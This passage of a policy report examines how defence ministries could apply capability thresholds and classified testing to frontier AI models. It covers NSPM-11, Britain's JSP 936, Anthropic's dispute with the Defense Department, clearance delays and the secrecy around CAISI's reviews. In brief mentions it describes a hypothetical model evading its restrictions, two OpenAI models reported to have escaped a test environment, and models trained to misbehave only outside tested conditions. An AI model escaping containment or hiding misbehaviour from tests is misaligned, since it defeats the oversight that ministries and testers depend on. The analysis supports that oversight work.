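Nobody wants the behaviour in the last row, including a cyber commander, who needs a tool that attacks the chosen network and then stops. The first and last rows are connected, because the skill that gets Tern into an enemy's network could also get it out of the ministry's own secure environment. A model that ignores its instructions could do far more damage if it is very good at hacking. So a ministry that wants the offensive ability has reason to be stricter than the bank about behaviour.

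If the ministry is free to choose its response, it could record an alarming score and do nothing, which would in effect restore the purpose-based exemption. To prevent this, the ministry could set a minimum response in advance, such as better protection for the weights and a senior official's signature, whatever the model is for.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, three days after the order that created the NSA's cyber benchmark. The memorandum replaced NSM-25 and governs the AI used by the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies.

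The memorandum requires this AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one copes with unexpected conditions. A steerable system's internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives, and a controllable system can be monitored and corrected. These criteria mostly test whether a system is fit for its purpose, so a Tern that broke into networks reliably and only on command could meet all four. A test of steerability or controllability might well detect a Tern that evades its restrictions, but the public text sets no capability level at which extra duties begin.

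Several parts of the scheme had deadlines in autumn 2026:

- The classified annex was due within 90 days, by 3 September. So was a roadmap for computing facilities, which should include an AI test range for national-security uses if Congress provides the money.
- Standardised methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation were due within 120 days, by 3 October. The Defense Department, acting through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to write them "at appropriate classification levels" and send them to two White House officials for review. Publication would follow only "where appropriate".

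Officials could therefore have met both deadlines without showing the public anything. The annex or the test methods may contain a capability threshold, but outsiders cannot check.

Paragraph 3(c) comes closest to borrowing a civilian standard. It calls for a policy on AI in national-security systems that is as consistent as possible with the government's rules for other systems, "to the extent appropriate". It cites M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office, as an example of those rules. But M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" uses of AI, so even perfect consistency with it would not produce a capability threshold.

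The memorandum also doesn't mention covered frontier models, although the NSA Director has a leading role in both documents. One sentence requiring agencies to check a model against the cyber benchmark before buying it could have connected the two.

The no-disable clause, which has attracted more attention, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help with retesting, because the ministry can test each significant update before approving it. But it could also delay urgent repairs. If Tern's developer discovered that the model was leaking data, it would have to wait for permission to fix the ministry's copy, so the ministry would need a way to test a fix within hours.

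Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements", so the Defense Department could keep testing a model after dropping its developer as a supplier. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The contracts may therefore contain more detail about the test standards than the memorandum does.

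Observers disagree about how much the memorandum changed. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), points out that the new memorandum has no equivalent to the framework that came with NSM-25, which banned some uses and required extra scrutiny of others. Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, sees more continuity than change in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the new approach "brings testing in-house". EPIC is right about the public text, but the earlier framework mainly restricted uses, so restoring it would not set a capability threshold either.

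The memorandum also gave the Defense Department until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people disagree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Because the directive applies to weapons, it would not cover a Tern that sorted reports, however capable the model was.

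### Congress, Britain and NATO

In section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, Congress had already required the Defense Department to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models, and to develop a standard framework for assessing them. The framework could include capability thresholds, but the section mainly concerns whether models perform well, are secure and suit the department's work.

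Nguyen wants Congress to use the following year's defence and intelligence bills to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law, including its testing requirements, and to fund independent evaluation. This would protect the testing programme from the next change of president, but it would not add a capability threshold unless Congress wrote one.

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is binding on all defence projects that include AI, from office software to weapons. Staff give each use of AI an ethical risk rating based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Individual defence organisations can approve "minor" and "moderate" risks, while "major" ones go to a ministry-wide committee. "Severe" and "critical" risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to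 ministers.

The rating depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A capability assessment usually measures the model with its safeguards off. Suppose the ministry uses Tern to answer questions about holiday allowances, with controls that keep it away from other systems. Under JSP 936 this could be a minor risk that a manager approves locally. A capability threshold would send the decision higher up, because if the controls failed, the ministry would have a model with expert hacking ability inside its personnel system. The ministry could combine the two approaches by rating every use of a model above the threshold as at least "major".

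JSP 936 is stronger on what happens after purchase. When a system changes hands, the receiving organisation's responsible officer must understand and accept the risk. When its use changes, staff must reassess how humans control it. If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Each major defence organisation also sends the senior civil servant an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. However, the cover note calls the document an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

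NATO's closest equivalent is the six principles for responsible use it adopted in 2021. One of them, governability, includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles contain no capability thresholds, and neither does JSP 936. If Britain and the United States both used Tern, they could agree on every principle and still have no shared measure of how dangerous their copies were.

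### The case for leaving it to the chain of command

Many officers and officials would object to a ministry applying thresholds set by outsiders. Commanders are responsible for the lives of their troops and for whether their use of force is lawful. They answer to ministers or a president, who answer to voters. The White House likewise traces military authority from voters to the President and then down to the troops. Tern's developer and the scientists at CAISI are not elected and will not face a court martial if a mission fails.

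Commanders also have to control the systems they are responsible for, and they don't control Tern if a supplier can switch it off in the middle of an operation. Even well-intentioned outside limits can do harm. A safeguard that makes Tern refuse to discuss explosives might be sensible for the public but deadly for a bomb-disposal team.

Outside testers also tend to see only part of the risk, because they can measure what Tern might do wrong but not what happens to a convoy that goes without it. A threshold that delays fielding by three months may seem cautious to a tester, but a commander whose enemy already has a similar model may think the delay is reckless. An enemy who knew the limits could also plan around them.

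Horowitz, who served in the Biden administration, writes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans in the chain of command to be responsible for military AI. JSP 936 similarly states that people, not machines, are accountable.

The argument is convincing about who should make the final decision, but it is a much weaker reason not to measure the model. In this design, the reviewers work for the ministry and the commander can receive their results. A commander who doesn't know that Tern sometimes evades its restrictions has less control over it. In an emergency, a senior official could accept the risk and field Tern anyway, as long as there was a record of who decided and why.

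Accountability also requires someone further up the chain to learn what happened. Horowitz warns that a system based on human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Crowell & Moring reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress concerning their executive-branch work, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Congress might have trouble learning of a bad test result that the Defense Department had ignored, even if Tern's developer knew about it.

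### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026 a dispute over Anthropic's Claude brought the chain-of-command argument before the courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose.

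Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might make government systems vulnerable to spying or sabotage. On 6 March the department told its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

The department had used two different statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases, with different results. In California, a judge found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's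 design" to stop it doing authorised work.

That ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

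The dispute supports part of the chain-of-command argument. A company that can retrain a model keeps a power over military operations that a rifle manufacturer doesn't have, and a ministry is right to worry about that. Military opinion was divided, though. The Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former heads of the armed services' departments and retired senior officers. It also records Anthropic's complaint that the department had called Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

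Anthropic's two bans were limits on use, not capability thresholds. The argument would have been much the same if Claude had been poor at hacking, because no test score can settle whether a government should use AI to watch its own citizens. The case is therefore evidence against letting suppliers veto missions, but it offers little evidence about whether the department's own reviewers should apply a civilian threshold.

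The judges' worries are a reason to test more. At the hearing in May, one of them called the model "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the department fears that a supplier will change Claude to refuse authorised tasks, it can run the same tests before and after each update and look for new refusals. This would be better than relying on the supplier's word, though it wouldn't catch every hidden change, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in circumstances that the tests don't include.

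The dispute could also make suppliers less willing to report dangerous capabilities. Suppose Tern crosses its developer's cyber threshold, and the developer's own policy forbids delivering the model without extra safeguards. The Defense Department might treat those safeguards as another attempt to restrict lawful use. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the department's demands. A developer with a large defence contract would have a reason to set its thresholds high or play down its results. If the ministry or the law set the threshold instead, the developer could report dangerous capabilities without appearing to dictate military policy.

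### Would borrowed thresholds lower military standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group, object to AI developers' tests for almost the opposite reason. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that military safety standards are already stricter than anything the AI companies use. If they are right, a ministry that adopted the companies' methods would lower its standards.

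Engineers have traditionally made dangerous technology safe by starting from how much harm a society decides to accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can then set targets for how often a safety system may fail when needed. On one common scale, the lowest level allows failure 1% to 10% of the time and the highest only 0.001% to 0.01%. Finally, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

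Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers' frameworks promise to avoid "catastrophe" without saying how much harm that means or how likely it may be. They also object that the companies use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for looser exercises than safety engineers or security specialists would recognise. Officials who know these terms may assume that a model has been assessed more rigorously than it has.

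General tests are also a poor guide to specific uses. Aviation authorities certify each aircraft design against requirements for that type, rather than using one test for all vehicles. Tern's score on hacking puzzles does not show whether it can translate an intercepted phone call in Arabic. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the Israeli military's use of AI models to transcribe and translate such calls when choosing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that these models handle Arabic badly.

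They also think capability evaluations have begun to replace traditional safety methods. The US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to assess generative AI, used "capabilities evaluation" instead of those methods, and a unit for rapid experimentation then replaced the task force. They fear that a lower standard for weapons would eventually lower the standard for power stations and policing, because civilian and military safety standards influence each other.

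They are right that a capability threshold cannot replace a fielding test. If a Tern-based tool translates 10,000 intercepted messages a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100 mistakes a day, some of which could get people killed. Its score on a cyber range would not reveal this error rate. A ministry that dropped its translation tests because Tern was below every capability threshold would be making the mistake they describe.

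However, the two kinds of threshold serve different purposes. Khlaaf and Myers West mean the most harm that a society will accept from a system. A capability threshold only triggers extra precautions, and was never meant to certify that models below it are fit for battle. A ministry can require both, and capability tests can fill a gap left by traditional methods. A safety case needs a defined use, but the ministry may not have decided on one when it first buys Tern, and a thief who steals the weights will choose their own. Reliability would then add to the danger, because a stolen hacking tool can do more harm if it always works.

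Their doubts about AI's abilities also look weaker now. In 2025 they called many of the feared capabilities speculative and wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. GPT-6 Astra's browser attacks and its success on AISI's hardest range make it hard to dismiss capability tests, although these results don't show that a model will be dependable in the confusion of war.

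The objection about who decides is harder to answer. Khlaaf and Myers West don't want technologists to choose how much danger the public should accept, and a ministry that copied OpenAI's definition of "Critical" would let a supplier do that. The ministry could avoid this by using the civilian tests but letting ministers or the legislature decide what score triggers extra duties. They might set a laxer threshold than the civilian one, but anyone cleared to see both figures could tell how much laxer it was, because the tests would be the same.

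## Whether classified testing can be staffed, equipped and done in time

A ministry can hold Tern to a civilian threshold only if it has enough security-cleared people to test it, and the other three designs also depend on cleared testers. Sceptics doubt that a government can find these people and get them working before the model is out of date. Optimists reply that the government already employs them. Much of this disagreement is about quantities, such as how long a clearance takes, and official figures exist for some of these quantities.

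### What a classified test needs

Suppose the NSA wants to know whether Tern can break into a replica of a foreign military network. It needs:

- specialists who understand both AI testing and network attacks, and who have clearances and a need to know
- computers that can run Tern, in a facility approved for secrets
- an agreement with the developer about who may hold the weights or use the model, and what happens afterwards
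- tasks that Tern did not see in training and that are still hard enough to distinguish it from weaker models.

Secrecy makes the agreement harder to reach. In an ordinary test, the developer can keep Tern on its own servers and let testers send it questions. Sending classified questions there would put government secrets on a company's machines, so the developer has to deliver the weights to a secure site or run Tern on computers that officials have approved for classified material. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 allow for classified testing, so at least some developers have accepted it in principle.

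### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the US government's background investigations. Its latest averages for contractors, reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, show that a first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate the person and 126 to reach a decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. During 2026, AI models went from completing AISI's small, weakly defended network for the first time to solving its hardest range in about the time a Top Secret clearance takes.

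Other official figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that Top Secret investigations fell from 157 days to 60, and Secret ones from 68 to 40. But these figures cover only the investigation, and only for the fastest 90% of cases. If the 60-day and 97-day averages described the same group of people, the slowest tenth of investigations would have to average about 430 days. The groups probably differ somewhat, so this is a rough estimate. Still, a team that needs one particular expert can't assume that the expert's case will be fast.

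The council's count of pending investigations also grew, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter from April to June.

Two of the council's other findings support a more optimistic view. About 80% of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. These recruits may not yet have access to secrets, so they might spend the first few months writing unclassified test software. More usefully, someone who already has a clearance can move to another part of the Defense Department in about two days, which is a good reason to recruit testers who are already cleared. An experienced NSA hacker, for example, can probably learn to test an AI model in much less than 243 days.

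All these figures are unreliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, a third by at least 20%. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, notes that one official report gave 104 days for Secret clearances and the next gave 92 for the same quarter, with no explanation. But an error of 20% would still leave the contractors' Top Secret figure at 194 days or more. *What DCSA Actually Does* puts the government's goal for these cases at 75 days, and even that is more than twice the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for access to a model. Uncleared people hired to test a particular model could not be cleared in time, so the team has to be in place before the model arrives.

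### Secure buildings and computers

Small companies and universities often know a lot about AI testing, but the cost, paperwork and delay of setting up a classified facility keep many of them out of classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes facilities that several organisations could share. According to Congress Docket, a House bill would order a review of how officials approve secure facilities, including whether shared commercial ones should be accepted for all kinds of classified defence work.

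DCSA completes less than 40% of the inspections it is supposed to make of contractors' existing sites, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Missed inspections won't slow down a test, but a developer that has to hand over a copy of Tern with its safeguards off could reasonably refuse to send the weights to a building that nobody has checked for years.

The computing power testers need depends largely on how many attempts they run at once. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports that Neon took about 21 minutes per task. If Tern worked at that speed, and the NSA gave it 600 tasks three times each, the test would take 26 days with one attempt at a time. With twenty attempts at once, it would take less than a day and a half. An attempt to break into a whole network could take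 much longer.

Testers shouldn't save time by running each task only once. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered each of 161 questions about scientific images three times. The models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, but the best were far more likely to get the same question right every time. Both results matter in a cyber test, because an attacker with time to spare may need only one success, while a model that succeeds every time is useful even to an attacker who gets a single chance.

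NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on national-security AI, called for a test range only if Congress funded it, so officials may not have had enough secure computing for this work. But eight AI companies have agreed to put their technology on the Defense Department's classified networks. Testers could use the copies on those networks, which would solve much of the computing problem for models already in service but not for unreleased ones.

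### CAISI's money and leadership

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 figure at $15 million because it adds part of a government loan. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the entire $10 million would pay for about 28 of them.

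IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for everything the administration has asked it to do. The President's 2027 budget request included $27 million, roughly enough for the basic work. Officials prepared that request before Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter, so Congress could easily find the money if it wanted to.

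Even the larger estimate may be too low. IFP assumes that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the people who built them for other work, but AISI's experience with its cyber ranges suggests that tests need updating sooner. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer provided useful information about new models, although a harder group still did. A testing centre therefore needs people to write new tasks every year. IFP also lists no separate item for classified buildings or computers in its breakdown, and it expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help build the weapons tests.

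CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director. The lack of a full-time director hurts classified testing more than CAISI's own work, because someone has to persuade the NSA and the weapons laboratories to take part, and an acting director who also runs NIST has little time to do that. Some observers told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

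CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 despite its small budget. It is less clear whether CAISI could also manage a programme of classified tests spread across several agencies.

### Thirty days and the pace of releases

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. OpenAI had GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 in use that autumn. If every Google model spent 30 days with the NSA, the agency would have two or three of them at a time, plus those from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

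This doesn't have to delay any release, because a developer can hand over the next model while the NSA is still testing the last one. But the agency would need several teams or a queue. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day limit, which would have reduced the overlap but given testers less than half as long with each model.

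Many new models don't need the full classified test. Neon, for example, scored only one point higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's general index. The NSA could give every model a short set of hacking tasks and run the full test only on those that did much better than earlier models. It should also consider the cost of running each model. Neon was about 17% cheaper per task than Carbon, and an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model.

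If a short first test took only a day or two, the NSA could also promise to tell developers within a week whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. The executive order lets developers ask this but sets no deadline for the answer, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out. Since the scheme is voluntary, Tern's developer may just release the model if it has heard nothing after a month.

### Writing tests that models have not seen

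Most of the labour in a capability assessment goes into building it, and contractors can do some of that building. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments, released a chemistry test called DualChem in October 2026. It was the first product of a research agreement Scale signed with CAISI in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

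*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of 600 questions, written by chemists, on topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules. A student with a failed experiment might ask such a question, and so might someone trying to make a poison. Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best got about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and 48% with a model's help, which was still lower than the best models scored alone.

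The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered most such questions anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was matched the experts' only weakly. This part of DualChem measures a model's judgement about what to answer, so it would be much less informative for a copy of Tern that its developer had trained not to refuse.

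DualChem is mixed evidence about feasibility. Government specialists advised on the scope and types of question while the contractor did most of the work, which is a good way to use scarce experts. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" do the same for other subjects, but it has a commercial interest in selling such tests. The first test appeared 20 months after the agreement, which is a long time in AI, although some of that time probably went into setting up the partnership. Scale also mentions no classified questions in its account, and the people writing and reviewing those would need clearances too.

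Fenkell also argued that governments need their own tests because models learn the ones that circulate widely. In July, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that deals with this problem (NIST, 2026). An organisation gives NIST unpublished data and a task. A developer submits a model, and NIST runs it on the data in an isolated environment. The developer learns the score but can't train on the data.

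AITE is still tiny. It began with results from one model on three tasks, which NIST (2026) describes as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, "as capacity allows", so a developer is not guaranteed a result within 30 days. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data and tasks, and promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not classified. A replica of a secret military network therefore could not go on AITE. But the NSA or a weapons laboratory could copy the procedure on a classified system, and a developer might trust it more readily if NIST had already used it in public.

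### Models that testers get late or not at all

Open-weight models are the easiest to test secretly, because the NSA can put the weights on classified computers and remove the safeguards without negotiating with anyone. They are also the hardest to test in time, because attackers have the weights by then too. Defenders can still learn from the test what to prepare for, and it can start at once if the agency has already built the tasks for a closed model. The agency may well have done so, since the open-weight models AISI tested were several months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

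A closed model from an uncooperative foreign developer is harder to test. American testers could use it only as ordinary customers do, by sending questions to the developer's servers. They couldn't send classified questions without revealing them to a foreign company, and they couldn't turn off the model's safeguards. An unclassified test is possible but would probably understate what the model can do. If the developer is in an allied country, that country's government could run the classified tests and share the results.

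A model that a company uses only internally may never come up for testing. The executive order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, according to the passage quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. If Tern's developer keeps it in-house to write code and do research, there is no release date to count from. Thieves could still steal the weights, and Tern could still get out of its test environment, as two of OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Fixing this gap would take a rule that starts the clock when a company finishes training a model or begins to use it, rather than more staff and better computers.

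A model that a ministry builds for itself poses fewer practical problems, because the ministry already has the weights, the secure computers and the cleared staff. But the people best qualified to test the model may be the ones building it, or may be busy with operations.

### Can existing laboratories absorb the work?

The strongest evidence for optimism is that cleared institutions have already done some of this work. Ten Energy Department laboratories belong to the taskforce that CAISI chairs, and the NNSA spent a year probing Claude for nuclear risks in a secure environment. NIST says it drafted the May 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with AI progress. On this view, the government needs to lend existing specialists to AI testing for a few weeks at a time rather than clear hundreds of new people, and some of the cleared research centres that might act as outside assessors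 could help.

This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons and probably for cyberattacks, where the NSA has the staff and the classified information. It is less sure that the testing can be done in time. The NNSA's year of work with Anthropic covered one company's models and one subject. A second round should be faster because the method now exists, but nobody has shown publicly that a laboratory can finish such a test in 30 days, or test several developers' models at once. The specialists also have other jobs, such as maintaining nuclear warheads, and their managers may not want to lend them out every time a company releases a model.

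To test a model, the government needs access to it as well as the right people. IFP reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release. A national shortage of cleared staff did not cause that delay.

There is less evidence that classified testing for chemical and biological weapons can be staffed, equipped and done in time. NSM-25 called only for a roadmap and a pilot project, and DualChem took 20 months with no reported classified component.

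The US government can therefore probably run classified cyber and nuclear tests on a handful of the most capable models each year with the people it has. The public evidence doesn't support a promise to test every capable model in every dangerous subject within 30 days. A law that covered all developers could still work if it required unclassified tests of every model and classified tests only of those that scored high. CAISI and the NSA could narrow the remaining disagreement, without helping attackers, by publishing how many models they test on classified systems each year and how long each test takes.

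## What is gained and lost when test results are classified

An attacker could do a lot with the NSA's tests but almost nothing with the number of models it tests. A full report on Tern would contain several kinds of information, and the case for secrecy is very strong for some and weak for others.

### Which parts of a result are dangerous

The most dangerous part is a specific, unfixed flaw, such as the one in the router, because anyone who reads about it can use it without Tern. The testers' methods are also sensitive, because the prompts and tools that got the best performance out of Tern would help anyone who stole a copy. A flaw loses most of its value once customers install the fix, but a good method may still work on next year's models.

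Test tasks can serve as attack instructions, end up in a developer's training data, or reveal what a government knows. If the NSA tests Tern on a replica of a foreign military network, the network's owner could learn from the replica how well American spies have mapped the real network, and would then change it. The answer key to a test on nuclear weapons is secret, but even a list of wrong answers could help a bomb-maker rule out approaches.

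There is usually little risk in publishing the number of tasks and attempts, the overall score, whether the safeguards were on and whether the model crossed the threshold. For example, "Tern solved 22 of 40 tasks" doesn't identify a router. OpenAI publicly reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level, and Irregular published Astra's success rates at each level of difficulty.

Classifying test results is sometimes justified. A breakdown by target could tell attackers where to aim, for example if Tern beat nearly every water-treatment system but no banks. A ministry may have good reason to hide even the overall score of a model that only it uses. Publishing a high score could also help a criminal choose between open-weight models. That risk is probably small, because criminals can try the models themselves, and a hospital that can't afford to test every new model gains more from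 the ranking than criminals do.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who ordered it. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

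The reported reason for the halt was a growing worry that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In her comment to the Journal, the White House spokeswoman praised the work of "numerous agencies" on the President's AI agenda but did not explain the halt.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold tasks and methods, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. CAISI had reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, whose weights anyone can download, and withholding results about such a model doesn't stop attackers from getting it. Officials might also have feared that CAISI's public scores would contradict the NSA's secret ones or hint at what the new benchmark contained. That would be a fair argument for a two-month pause, until the benchmark was due.

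The pause has lasted longer than that. An Associated Press article that ABC News published on 8 November said CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can't easily tell how complete the halt is. CAISI's comparison of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models is public, and the centre is still taking comments on its draft guidance about measuring uplift. But the public knows very little about how unreleased American models did in CAISI's tests.

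Some objections came from the President's own party. In a letter to the White House, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's work on AI and argued for publication on security grounds. CAISI had found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and its public reports helped American researchers and businesses avoid them, whereas classified reports would have warned only the few people cleared to read them.

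### The unpublished framework

The voluntary testing framework that officials finished at the start of August 2026 was apparently not classified at the time, but a White House official still declined to describe its contents. Maria Curi of Axios reported on 3 August that the official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that the White House did not plan to publish it. Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmarking process classified, but it does not require the framework to be kept secret or published.

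According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. The second reason is weak, since agencies often publish drafts and revise them. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the outlet there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". He seems to be right about most of the framework. Developers need to know how to submit a model, how long the review lasts and who will have access to the weights. Publishing those details would not help anyone attack a router.

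Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework's text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. It sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it wanted the text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, but not classified benchmarks or thresholds.

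The first release came quickly, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

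On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what officials had found, which came to 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government treats as the record on legal authority
- 28 records, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

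None of the listed records was described as terms for joining the clearinghouse. The Information reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. This seems inconsistent with what the official told reporters in August. Someone may have classified the document afterwards, which Executive Order 13526 allows even after a request for it, provided that a senior official takes part and each document is considered separately. Or the framework may contain a classified passage, such as the threshold, and the official was speaking loosely. Either way, it is hard to believe that officials could not release even one sentence of the seven pages, because the executive order that required the framework already sets out publicly much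 of what it had to cover.

The government has a better argument for withholding the emails. It drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A list of the organisations already using Tern to fix their networks would also show attackers which ones were not using it. But disclosing the criteria for choosing partners would not reveal either kind of information.

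As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these arguments, and the framework was still secret.

The rules against over-classification would not have helped much with either of the decisions made that summer. They limit what officials may classify and for how long, but they don't require anyone to publish an unclassified report. CAISI's findings and the August framework could therefore remain unpublished without any official having to identify the damage that disclosure would do.

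### What outsiders lose

Developers that haven't seen the framework have to guess at its rules. This puts small developers at a commercial disadvantage to large ones that have read the rules and can plan releases around a 30-day review. Nolan found that companies working with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit them for review, or what would happen if they did. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published.

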